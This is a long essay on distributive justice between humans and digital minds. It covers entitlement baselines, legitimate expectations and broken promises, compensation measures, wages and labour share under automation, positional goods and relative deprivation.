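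The concept of harm can still be useful for narrower questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* report that Alan Wertheimer, who defends a moralized account of coercion, thinks several baselines are useful and the right one depends on what is at issue. A court deciding how much compensation humans should get for destroyed property can compare what they had before with what they have now. A legislature deciding how to divide next year's output can't use that comparison without assuming that the existing division was fair.

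### Rival entitlements in the standard case

Different theories of entitlement give very different results for the same 500 units. Suppose humans are 2 percent of all minds. If every mind has an equal claim, humans are due 200 units and have 300 too many. Now suppose that humans own data centres, power stations and other capital that earns 60 percent of output, and that owners are entitled to what their capital earns. Humans are then due 6,000 units, and the allocator has withheld 5,500 of them.

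| Basis of entitlement | Humans are due | Digital minds are due | Humans' 500 units compared with their due |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Digital minds keep all the growth that depended on them | 150 | 9,850 | 350 over |
| Every mind has an equal claim | 200 | 9,800 | 300 over |
| Existing humanity keeps 10 percent | 1,000 | 9,000 | 500 short |
| The published plan is binding | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,500 short |
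| Joint owners split the gain from cooperation equally | 5,075 | 4,925 | 4,575 short |
| Humans own capital that earns 60 percent of output | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5,500 short |

Whether the plan itself promised humans too little or too much depends on the row. If humans own most of the capital, promising them 2,000 units already meant planning to take two thirds of their income. If every mind has an equal claim, the same promise would have given humans ten times their due.

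Each basis in the table divides all 10,000 units, so any shortfall for one side is an equal excess for the other. Digital minds can therefore appeal to moralized baselines as easily as humans can. Measured against equal division, the allocator has harmed them by 300 units, and carrying out the published plan would have harmed them by 1,800. They can also argue that they are due nearly all the growth, because without them output would have been only 150. Humans could answer that the growth depended on both, since digital minds would not have existed without humans.

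Digital minds could also challenge the claim based on ownership. Some of the capital that humans own might be digital minds, or the hardware those minds need to live. Suppose that 45 of the 60 percentage points come from owning digital minds and that nobody can rightfully own a being with moral status. The human claim then falls from 6,000 units to 1,500. Freeing the digital minds would leave their owners with less income than before, as abolition did for slave owners. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The owners lost some of what they had held, but nothing they were entitled to.

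Even equal division depends on facts that someone could manipulate. If every digital mind made one copy of itself, humans would fall from 2 percent of all minds to about 1 percent, and their equal claim would fall from 200 units to about 101. Anyone who defends equal division as a baseline has to say whether a new copy acquires a full claim at once, and whether its makers must provide for it out of their own share.

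## Legitimate expectations as a ground for complaint

A legitimate expectation is a prediction about one's future treatment that is well enough grounded to support a claim when someone frustrates it. The plan promised humans 2,000 units, and people believed it, but they received 500. They can complain about this without showing that the promised 20 percent was a fair share. Humans and digital minds can agree on what the allocator said even if they never agree on a theory of fair shares.

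Predicting a share, relying on it, being promised it and being entitled to it are different things. An analyst who studies the allocator's past decisions and forecasts that humans will get a 20 percent share has only made a prediction, and nobody wrongs her if it turns out false. A couple who sell their farm because they believe her forecast have relied on it. If she is wrong, the mistake costs them money, but it isn't the allocator's fault. If the allocator publishes the 20 percent share as a commitment, it has made a promise. If humans own the power stations that earn the income, they may be entitled to the share even if nobody predicted or promised it. A promise doesn't guarantee an entitlement, since a thief who promises you half of what he stole can't make it yours.

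### Plans built on an unjust share

People can lose a great deal when their plans fail, even if they were never due the share they planned on. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) discuss greenhouse gas emissions in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*. In 2000, people in highly industrialized countries emitted an average of 11.4 tons of carbon dioxide each, while the world average was 4 tons. Limiting warming to between 2.0 and 2.4 degrees would require the world average to fall to between 0.6 and 2 tons. If emissions were divided equally, the industrialized countries would have to cut theirs by 82 to 95 percent. Most people in these countries therefore expect to go on emitting at a level that Meyer and Sanklecha consider unjust.

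People build their lives around the resources they expect to have. A student might choose a distant university because she can fly home regularly, and then train for a job in an industry that burns a lot of fuel. If flights become unaffordable, she can't undo those choices. Meyer and Sanklecha (2014) argue in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* that frustrating such expectations would cause people significant harm.

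This harm is separate from the loss of the emissions. Suppose two people end up with the same small allowance. One always knew she would get it and became a teacher near her home, while the other spent ten years training as a pilot. They have the same resources now, but only the pilot has wasted ten years, whether or not he feels disappointed. Similarly, two people with equal parts of the 500 units can be in very different positions if only one took on thirty years of debt because of the plan.

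Meyer and Sanklecha argue that an institution can give rise to expectations that matter even if it isn't perfectly just, as long as it is legitimate. This is their reply to the objection that losses shouldn't count if they result from the person's own unjust way of life.

### Three tests for an expectation

Meyer and Sanklecha distinguish epistemic legitimacy, political legitimacy and moral permissibility. An expectation is epistemically legitimate if there are good grounds for believing it. Someone who wakes up convinced that Austria will give her 50 million euros has no such grounds, so she can't claim that Austria wronged her when the money doesn't arrive. An expectation that things will go on as they are is epistemically legitimate only if it rests on an accurate picture of the present and there is no good reason to think that things will change radically in the period concerned.

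Political legitimacy depends on what the state may stop people from doing. If a legitimate state's legitimate laws allow people to emit at the present level, officials may not force them to emit less. But the state may change the law and then force them to emit less.

To judge moral permissibility, Meyer and Sanklecha consider four excuses for acting on an expectation of an unjustly high level:

- The person couldn't reasonably have known that the level was unjust.
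- People reasonably disagree about whether it is unjust.
- The person has no morally better alternative.
- The alternatives cost far too much for the good they would do.

They largely reject the first excuse for emissions after 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its second report. They also reject the second, because people may reasonably disagree about the right level of emissions but not about whether it must be far lower. The other two are stronger, because one person who gives up flying makes almost no difference to the climate and may have to give up a career. But these excuses don't cover waste, such as using an inefficient light bulb when an equally good one causes fewer emissions.

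Meyer and Sanklecha conclude that the burden of frustrating people's expectation that they can keep emitting as before deserves some weight, but they don't claim that people should be allowed to continue. A state that imposes cuts should do so with as little disruption as an effective solution to climate change permits.

### Forecasts of radical change

The epistemic test is the hardest to pass for humans who expect to keep their present share of the economy. Meyer and Sanklecha think that expectations about emissions remained legitimate after the discovery of climate change because states could respond to it within their existing legal systems. They concede that these expectations would be illegitimate if the response required a complete revolution in ways of life, production and political organization.

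Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would be a revolution of this kind, and people have been forecasting it publicly for years. Many of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed think that digital minds could well exist by 2050. Anyone who takes such forecasts seriously has a good reason not to assume that in thirty years humans will still receive nearly everything the economy produces. On Meyer and Sanklecha's test, that reason is enough to defeat the expectation that humans will keep their present share.

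Other expectations can remain reasonable despite the same forecasts. A forecast that output will grow a hundredfold gives humans no reason to expect less than the 100 units they already have. If courts and property law continue, a woman who owns a house can still expect to keep it. The expectation of 2,000 units also allows for change, because the plan was a response to the arrival of digital minds. Whether people had good grounds to believe the plan depends on the allocator's record and its power to carry the plan out.

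Forecasts can also make people partly responsible for their own losses. Someone who took out a thirty-year loan before anyone took digital minds seriously had little reason to prepare for them, but someone who borrowed after reading that there was an even chance of upheaval accepted that risk. *Ex Ante/Ex Post* defends rescuing people from the results of their risky choices in at least some cases, but concludes that most legal changes don't provide a compelling case for it.

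But if warnings defeat expectations, an allocator could add "subject to change" to every plan it published. It could then persuade humans to give up valuable claims in return for a promise, and later say nobody should have believed the promise.

### Just institutions and responsible agencies

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls ties legitimate expectations to just institutions. People who do what the public rules of a just scheme encourage them to do acquire a right to what those rules offer. Matravers, in *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment*, gives the example of a brain surgeon. Society has reasons to offer high salaries so that talented people will train as brain surgeons. Once a surgeon has trained, justice requires society to pay her the high salary, whether or not she deserved it in some deeper sense.

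It is less clear whether unjust rules can create legitimate expectations. In a 1975 article, the philosopher Allen Buchanan reads Rawls as holding that only just institutions can create them. Rawls requires institutions to benefit the worst off as much as possible, so new information about how to do this could make a just scheme unjust overnight, and every expectation formed under it would lose its legitimacy. Suppose that digital minds are among the worst off, and an economist discovers in year 29 that they would do better if humans received 5 percent of resources. Humans who had planned for 20 percent for decades would then have no complaint. Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, doubts that Rawls held this view, because Rawls was describing an ideally just society and didn't say what happens elsewhere.

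Matravers argues that no real society is fully just, so if expectations counted only under just schemes, the theory couldn't guide anyone. But honouring every expectation would be absurd. If a college announced that it would burn students at the stake for missing chapel, the students would know what to expect, but burning them would still be an outrage. Matravers therefore recommends judging each case on its merits, and suggests that expectations carry no weight when they come from rules that violate basic rights.

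Even so, some expectations formed under a bad government can still count. Matravers imagines a black man in apartheid South Africa who is disabled after a conflict with the police at a demonstration and expects a weekly welfare payment. There is something obscene about such a government giving him a handout, but the reasons to pay him are overwhelming. Similarly, even if humans have no claim to income from owning digital minds, their expectation of a pension from the government that allowed this ownership could still count.

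Brown ties legitimacy to responsibility instead of justice. On this account, an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if and only if the agency took on the job of deciding the matter and was then responsible for creating the expectation. An agency can create one deliberately, by giving an assurance, or negligently, by letting people count on a practice that it knows will change. In one case, Trafford Council in England knew for a year that a woman was using public care payments to employ her son, which its policy didn't normally allow. It then gave her four weeks' notice that the payments would stop. An ombudsman found that the council's silence had given the family a legitimate expectation.

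However, a clear warning can relieve an agency of responsibility. Italian investors in Greek government bonds had expected the European Central Bank to go on accepting the bonds as collateral. The EU's General Court rejected their claim because the bank had made only general statements and had said it couldn't control what happened to the bonds. But Brown requires reasonable steps to prevent false expectations, and adding "subject to change" to everything hardly qualifies if the allocator is also urging people to rely on its plan.

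Brown's account fits the standard case well, at least if the allocator is a public body or has a similar role. The allocator decided the human share and published the plan, so humans' expectation of 2,000 units was legitimate even if the plan was unfair to digital minds. The allocator therefore has an obligation to keep its word, but stronger reasons, possibly including the claims of digital minds, can override it. The account gives much less support to people who merely assumed that the human share would never fall.

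Another version focuses on deception. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* proposes that people should not harm others by wrongfully causing them to have false expectations. This principle applies to an allocator that published the 20 percent plan only for show, since humans who believed it may have wasted years of work.

Fergus Green takes a more sceptical approach. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) considers coal workers and coal companies that lose out under climate laws, and asks which losers governments should help. *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations* (Green 2020), as its title indicates, deals with such changes without using the concept. The coal industry shows why this is attractive. A miner and a shareholder may have relied on the same law for thirty years, but the shareholder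 can sell his shares, while a 55-year-old miner in a town with one employer may never find another job. Need and difficulty in adapting seem to explain who should get help better than expectations do. But they don't explain why someone the government misled has a complaint against it that an equally needy person who guessed wrong does not.

### A home for life

English courts sometimes hold a public body to its promises. O'Hanlon (1999) reports in *NHS not liable for all nursing care* that Pamela Coughlan was severely injured in a road accident in 1971. In 1993, she and seven other disabled patients agreed to leave a hospital that was closing and move to a new facility, Mardon House. The health authority had promised her that it would be her home for life, and *Legitimate Expectation* (2001) notes that she relied on this promise when she moved. Five years later, the authority decided to close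 Mardon House, citing financial reasons.

In 1999, the Court of Appeal ruled that the decision to close the home was unlawful. The authority had misinterpreted its legal duties and used unlawful eligibility criteria for long-term care. It had also broken a clear promise without justification, which the court considered unfair enough to be an abuse of power. Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* adds that the authority hadn't shown that any public interest overrode the promise. A stronger reason for closing the home might therefore have led to a different result.

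*Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations* (Vitale 2025) discusses the theory that courts enforce official promises in order to protect citizens' trust in officials. The legal scholar Joe Tomlinson objects that Coughlan kept asking for reassurance, which suggests that she didn't trust the authority, but that her distrust would surely have made no difference to her case. If he is right, humans who doubted the allocator's plan could still complain when the allocator broke its promise.

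Humans would probably still lose in an English court. Vitale describes *Coughlan* as one of the few cases in which courts have enforced a legitimate expectation, and reports that courts protect an expectation of a particular benefit only if officials promised it to one person or a small group. According to One Pump Court's *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a tribunal recently held a minister to assurances that one man would receive refugee status. Claims about general policy are less likely to succeed. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Martin v Chancellor of Exchequer* (2026), a High Court judge found that the claimants never had a legitimate expectation of the consultation they wanted, and that the matter was in any case not one for the courts.

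A promise to eight people binds the state more firmly than a promise to millions. Benny Tai, another scholar whom Vitale discusses, argues that if trust is the reason for enforcing promises, promises to large groups should be harder to break, because more people may lose faith in the government. But enforcing a promise about one building leaves the rest of a government's budget alone, while enforcing the 20 percent plan would settle how to divide a fifth of the economy, which many people would want a legislature to decide. This is a reason for judges to stay out of the matter, but it doesn't make the promise worthless or excuse the legislature from considering it.

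### Paying for a broken plan

If the allocator owes humans something for breaking its promise, contract law offers two main ways to calculate how much. Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished them in a 1936 article, *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*. The expectation measure puts people where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise, while the reliance measure puts them where they would have been if it had never made the promise.

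Suppose that humans gave up claims to land and energy sites because they trusted the plan, and that these claims would have left them with 700 units. They now have 500. Their reliance loss is 200 units, and their expectation loss is 1,500. The reliance loss depends on what they gave up, while the expectation loss stays the same:

| What humans would have had without the promise | Reliance loss | Expectation loss |
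|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 700 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1,900 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

The reliance loss of 200 units is a harm on the counterfactual account because humans would have been better off if the allocator had never published the plan, even though they have five times what they started with. Critics can show this without proving that 20 percent was fair, but they have to show that the claims worth 700 units belonged to humans, which digital minds might dispute.

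Fuller and Perdue thought that people generally have a stronger case for recovering reliance losses than for recovering what they expected, because relying on a promise has cost them something they had, while the expectation measure gives them something they never had. They defended the expectation measure partly on the practical ground that people often rely on a promise by passing up other opportunities, which are hard to prove or value later. For example, humans might have stopped bargaining for joint ownership of the energy sites because the plan seemed to have settled the matter, and nobody could say exactly what that bargaining would have gained them. An allocator that had to repay only provable losses could therefore profit from making and breaking promises.

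*Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations* (Brown, 2011) considers three reasons for making public bodies pay: people need security to plan their lives, governments need to make credible commitments, and fairness requires governments to treat individuals justly. Brown thinks fairness is the strongest justification. Governments that can't pay could at least warn people early enough to change their plans, or give them priority for some other public benefit.

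Money is a poor substitute for keeping some promises. Coughlan wanted to stay in her home, as the authority had promised, and money would not have given her that. The allocator promised resources, so giving humans 1,500 units in compensation would amount to carrying out the plan. If the allocator has good reason not to carry it out, full compensation is no easier to justify. The realistic alternatives are to compensate humans for what they lost by relying on the promise or to make the change gradually.

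A gradual change is most useful if people are already living on the larger share. Suppose humans receive 2,000 units a year and the allocator wants to reduce this to 500. It could cut the payment by 150 units each year for ten years. Over the decade, humans would get 6,750 units more than if it had made the whole cut at once. Keeping the payment at 2,000 would have given them 15,000 more than the immediate cut. The slower change would give people time to pay off debts and learn new trades, but the payment would still end at 500.

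Digital minds can have legitimate expectations too. If the allocator adopts the 5 percent rule and a million digital minds then make plans that depend on the other 95 percent, restoring the old plan would frustrate their expectations. The longer the rule lasts, the more people and digital minds will have built their lives around it, so human complaints based on expectations should come early.

These complaints also weaken over generations. Dana, born after the allocator dropped the plan, never expected the 2,000 units or gave anything up for them. Her parents may deserve repayment for what they lost by trusting the allocator, or more time to adjust. She might inherit less because of their losses, and could perhaps claim something for that. But a broken promise to her parents doesn't by itself entitle her to a fifth of the economy.

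## What a small share of a large economy can buy

Humans in the standard case end up with 500 units, five times what they started with, in an economy that has grown a hundredfold. How well they live depends on what 500 units will buy when much richer parties want some of the same things. It may also depend on how much people mind having less than others.

### When wages rise and labour's share falls

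The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as pay. In the United States it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The same paper estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages, although pay in some sectors could fall.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models how wages can rise while the labour share falls. If the stock of AI grows by 10 percent, wages rise by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.38 percent, so the labour share falls by about 1 percent. This requires AI to be a good enough substitute for labour that the labour share falls rather than rises, but not so good that wages fall too.

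Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a more extreme case. The model assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do all economically valuable work at some finite cost in computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy. People may keep some work that growth can do without, such as hospitality. In the simplest version, where growth depends on every kind of work, output is:

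Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything human workers can do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn A times H, which is what it would cost to replace them. Suppose A is 1, H is 100 and Q rises from 100 to 9,900. Output rises from 200 to 10,000 while total wages stay at 100, so the labour share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

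Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If some workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, this move couldn't raise total output, so the workers must already have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The argument covers workers as a group, so an individual can still lose, for example when AI takes over the last task that only people with her skills could do.

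The argument also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If people in the zone need land or energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. But a worker who owns no land could still lose, because that total can rise while wages fall. The economist Anton Korinek makes a similar point in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. The theory of comparative advantage implies that humans and machines can both gain from trade, but not that humans will earn enough to live on.

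Rising wages today are weak evidence about wages later. In a simulation from Korinek's recent lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then plummet. Other models are more favourable to workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that the labour share can stay above zero if physical work remains expensive to automate. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income can survive even as the last human tasks disappear, if technology or capital makes the remaining work productive enough.

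### Owners, taxpayers and copies

The human share of income includes income from capital as well as labour, so if humans own all the machines, they can receive all the income without doing any work. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, will rise to 100 percent. Absolute wages could still be very high.

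However, ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public stock held by households, and the bottom half own 1 percent. If humans divided their 500 units in the same way, the poorer half of humanity would have 5 units but would need 40 for adequate lives.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital, and humans own nothing and live on a tax on that capital. In this model, the best tax rate for humans equals the rate at which they discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year. A higher rate gives them more now but slows the growth of what they can tax later. For example, if the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed, a 4 percent tax lets human income grow by about 15 percent a year. A 20 percent tax would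 bring in five times as much in the first year, but the capital would shrink by 4 percent a year, and by the tenth year humans would receive less than under the 4 percent tax.

So a small share can be best for humans even if only their interests count. This model gives the AI entity's welfare no weight, and the tax is low only because humans gain from waiting.

All these results could fail if the number of claimants grows as fast as the economy, as in Shulman and Bostrom's basic income example, where equal payments fall below human subsistence. They add that digital minds might keep copying themselves until their wages barely covered their hardware costs, which would make the demand for transfer payments effectively unlimited. If the 10,000 units in the standard case were divided equally among all minds, humans would fall below the 80 they need once there were more than 124 digital minds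 for each human. If humans start as 2 percent of all minds, the digital population would pass that point in fewer than two doublings. Doubling output would offset only one further doubling of the digital population.

Resource scarcity could produce the same result even without a rule of equal payments. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a scenario in which superintelligent entities take a growing share of scarce resources and push most humans below subsistence.

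### Is 0.01 percent nearly as good as everything?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving humans 0.01 percent of resources may be "90+%" as desirable, from an ordinary human perspective, as giving them everything. They give no formula for this figure. Whether they are right depends on how fast the economy grows and how quickly extra resources stop improving people's lives.

If x is human holdings divided by what humans hold today, well-being might be 1 − 1/x, which is zero at today's level and approaches a maximum of 1. If the economy grows a million-fold and humans hold 0.01 percent of it, x is 100 and well-being is 0.99. Holding all of it would bring well-being to 0.999999, so the small share is about 99 percent as good.

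Well-being could instead be log x, so that every tenfold increase in holdings improves life by the same amount. This function is also zero at today's level but has no maximum. A hundredfold increase is then worth a third as much as a million-fold increase. For 0.01 percent of the economy to be 90 percent as good as all of it, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10^40.

| Growth of the economy | Human share | x | Percent as good as everything, if well-being is 1 − 1/x | Percent as good as everything, if well-being is log x |
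|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100-fold | 5% | 5 | 81 | 35 |
| 100-fold | 20% | 20 | 96 | 65 |
| Million-fold | 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 33 |
| 10^33-fold | 0.01% | 10^29 | Almost 100 | 88 |
| 10^40-fold | 0.01% | 10^36 | Almost 100 | 90 |

The fourth row uses figures that Restrepo cites for computing capacity, which might eventually rise from about 10^21 operations per second to 10^54. Even if output grew by the same factor, a 0.01 percent share would fall just short of 90 percent on the log formula. Moving the zero point makes little difference. If a life with a tenth of today's holdings counted as zero, the economy would still need to grow by a factor of 10^39 for that share to reach 90 percent.

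Evidence from people alive today doesn't settle which formula is better. *Income and Emotional Well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that for most Americans happiness keeps rising roughly in line with the logarithm of income, but among the unhappiest fifth it stops rising at about $100,000 a year. Nobody in such surveys is a million times richer than the average person, so applying the log formula to a million-fold increase is a guess.

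Gambles are another way to compare the formulas. Suppose you can have either a hundred times today's holdings for certain, or a one-in-three chance of a million times today's holdings and otherwise no change. The log formula implies the two are equally good. Few people would take the gamble, which suggests the log formula overstates how much most of us would gain from enormous wealth. Shulman and Bostrom's claim is therefore reasonable for a million-fold increase.

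But it is wrong for slower growth. In the standard case, 0.01 percent of the economy would be 1 unit, which is one eightieth of what humans need.

The choice of formula also affects how long humans should wait for their money. Korinek and Lockwood's 4 percent tax is based on the log formula. With a formula equivalent to 1 − 1/x, the best rate is about 11 percent if the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax. People whose needs are nearly satisfied gain less from a much richer future, so they should take more now.

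### Scarce goods and positional goods

Both formulas assume that human well-being depends only on what humans have. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that this is false for some goods. Growth can give everyone more food and clothing, but not a senior job or a house in an unspoiled place. Hirsch called these positional goods, and compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which helps nobody see better once everyone does it.

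*Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (Brighouse and Swift, 2006) uses a narrower definition, in which a good is positional if its value to the person who has it depends on how much they have compared with others. A degree that is useful mainly for getting ahead of other applicants becomes less useful to you when more of them have one. Political influence similarly becomes less useful to you when others have more of it.

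A good can be scarce without being positional in this sense. In his lecture, Korinek says that economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, so even a very rich economy has scarce goods. A vineyard is scarce, and richer rivals can prevent you from buying one, but their vineyards don't make yours produce worse grapes or become a worse place to live. By contrast, you can keep your degree or your good lawyer and still lose out when rivals get better ones.

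#### An auction for land

Suppose humans and a rival group each earn 100 units and spend 10 percent of their income bidding for the same 100 hectares of land. Each bids 10 units, so the price is 0.2 units per hectare and each gets 50 hectares. Human income then rises fivefold to 500, and the rivals' income rises a hundredfold to 10,000. Humans now bid 50 units and the rivals 1,000. The price rises to 10.5 units per hectare, so humans get less than 5 hectares, under a tenth of what they got before, even though they spend five times as much.

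This doesn't necessarily make them worse off, because if other prices stay the same, they can buy five times as much of everything else. By a standard formula that weights each good by its share of spending, humans are more than three times as well off as before. They would be worse off only if land took up more than about 41 percent of everyone's spending.

The result is much worse if humans need a certain amount of land to survive. Suppose growing their food takes 20 hectares and the rivals spend half their income on the other 80. When each group earned 100 units, the 20 hectares cost humans 12.5 units. Now they cost 1,250, and although human income has risen fivefold to 500, humans can no longer buy enough land to feed themselves.

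Official statistics could show human purchasing power rising when most humans can afford less of what they need. This could happen if the statistics use an average price index based mostly on what the rivals buy, and computing gets cheaper while farmland gets more expensive.

But owning land can reverse the result. If humans own 50 hectares at the start, they can keep the land or sell it for 525 units, more than their whole income. Taxes could also help people who own no land. Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments can tax land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits heavily without reducing production, because a tax won't reduce the supply of these resources. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. If that share held in the standard case, taxing away all the income from natural resources would raise 500 units.

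#### The price of a phone

AI is already competing with consumers for memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December 2026 forecast by the market research firm IDC. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and 16.5 percent in 2027, or about 50 percent over the two years. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

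Part of the increase in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market, so the same phone may not cost 50 percent more. But that is little help to someone who can only afford a cheap phone. Popal (2026), an analyst at IDC, writes that consumers are paying directly for scarce memory.

The shortage results from competition from AI data centres, not from claims by digital minds. The companies that buy the chips serve human customers, some of whom may gain more from AI than they lose on phones. Memory also differs from land because manufacturers can build factories to make more of it. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. Until then, someone whose income rises by 10 percent may still have to keep an old phone longer.

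### Having less than other people

People can also feel poor because others have more, even if those others don't raise prices. In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice*, Runciman (1966) says that someone is relatively deprived of a thing if they lack it, want it, see that others have it and think they could feasibly have it too. The idea came from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen were more satisfied with their chances of promotion than men in the air corps, although air corps men were promoted far more often. One explanation is that an airman who hadn't been promoted could see many others who had.

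Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others. Far fewer chose to have less holiday time in order to have more than others.

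The choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may not have believed that prices would stay the same. If everyone else earned $200,000, houses in good neighbourhoods would probably cost more. Someone who chose the lower income for this reason was worried about affording scarce goods, not about status.

Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used surveys of about 10,000 Americans interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s. People with the same income were less happy if they lived in areas where others earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. The effect was stronger among people who socialized more with their neighbours, which suggests that comparison was at least part of the cause.

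Luttmer studied modest income differences between people who lived near each other, so there is little reason to trust that the same relationship would apply to humans and digital minds. If it did, a fivefold rise in human income and a hundredfold rise in digital income would make humans about as unhappy as a 95 percent pay cut.

Experiments give better evidence about causes. After a newspaper put the salaries of University of California employees online, Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (*Inequality at Work*, 2012) told a random selection of employees about the website. Although nobody's pay had changed, those paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those paid more than the median became no more satisfied.

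In 2001, Norwegian newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) compared surveys from before and after the change, and people with more and less internet access. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction grew by 21 percent.

### Would humans compare themselves with digital minds?

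People compare themselves with some groups more than others. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, ran an experiment with 2,060 employees of a large company, some of whom received accurate information about others' salaries. Employees who learned that their peers earned 10 percent more than they had thought worked about 9.4 percent fewer hours. Those who learned the same about their managers worked about 1.5 percent more hours. Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2023), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, found that Danes consider inequality among co-workers and people with the same education more unfair than inequality in society as a whole.

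Humans may therefore care very little about a data centre that uses a thousand times as much energy as they do. They are more likely to care if a digital mind does the same job in the same office for more pay. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could become part of human social life as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants, and that people might have closer ties to them than to human strangers. People would compare themselves even more naturally with a digital copy of a friend.

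Runciman's feasibility condition is also relevant here. A human probably can't live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, so she may not feel deprived when a digital mind does. She may well feel deprived of the 1,500 units that humans were promised, but she would partly be comparing what she has with what she expected.

The result could also depend on whether people compare groups or individuals. In the standard case, humans have 5 percent of the resources. If they are 2 percent of all minds, the average human has more than two and a half times as much as the average digital mind. Humans might feel poor if they thought about their collective share, but rich if they compared themselves with a digital co-worker. The co-worker could have grounds to complain, unless it needed much less to live equally well.

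Comparisons with other humans would probably still matter most to people. Someone with no investments may be less troubled by the 95 percent that goes to digital minds than by a former classmate who owns shares in the companies that run them.

### Does envy support a claim?

Relative deprivation is unpleasant, so it can make someone worse off even when their holdings rise. On the counterfactual account, a pay disclosure that makes an employee miserable harms her. It doesn't follow that she has a claim to higher pay, or that her employer should have kept the salaries secret.

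The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that moral decisions should ignore preferences based on envy or malice. One reason to agree is that counting envy would favor whoever feels it most strongly. Developers could build digital minds that suffered intensely whenever humans had anything, and those minds would have a strong claim to the last 500 units. If we reject that claim, we can't base a human claim only on how much humans envy digital minds.

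Another reason is that an allocator could relieve envy without giving humans anything more. The Norwegian evidence suggests that poorer people would be happier if they knew less about what others had. If the allocator hid the accounts, humans might feel better while still receiving 500 units. But if they had been entitled to 2,000, they would still be owed the other 1,500.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that envy is excusable when inequality is so great that it damages people's self-respect and they can't reasonably be expected to overcome the feeling. This might apply to humans who saw that nothing they could do was useful to anyone. Restrepo notes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped, and that this would no longer be true if machines did everything that growth depends on. But a larger human share wouldn't necessarily help, since someone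 with 2,000 units could feel just as useless as someone with 500.

Complaints about positional goods are stronger because they don't depend on envy. Suppose a woman goes to court against a company whose digital lawyers can read every relevant case in seconds. She has a better lawyer than her parents could have afforded, but she loses because the company's lawyers are better still. Brighouse and Swift point out that when a good is positional, reducing what the better-off have can make the worse-off better off in absolute terms. A rule that limited both sides to equally capable lawyers could help her without giving her more resources.

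## Whether falling short of expectations lowers well-being

Humans in the standard case expected 2,000 units and received 500. Disappointment is unpleasant, so it could lower their well-being even though they have five times the 100 units they started with. If it left them worse off than they were at the start, even the temporal account would imply a harm. Whether the expectation was justified doesn't matter here, since people can be as disappointed by the failure of an unreasonable expectation as by the failure of a reasonable one.

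### Gains and losses from a reference point

Economists traditionally assumed that people judge an outcome by the total wealth it leaves them with. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) thought this psychologically unrealistic. Someone considering a $20 bet on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, not about two slightly different levels of total wealth. The reference point is the level against which a person experiences an outcome as a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) introduced a theory in which people are also loss averse, which means that losing a sum affects them more than gaining the same sum.

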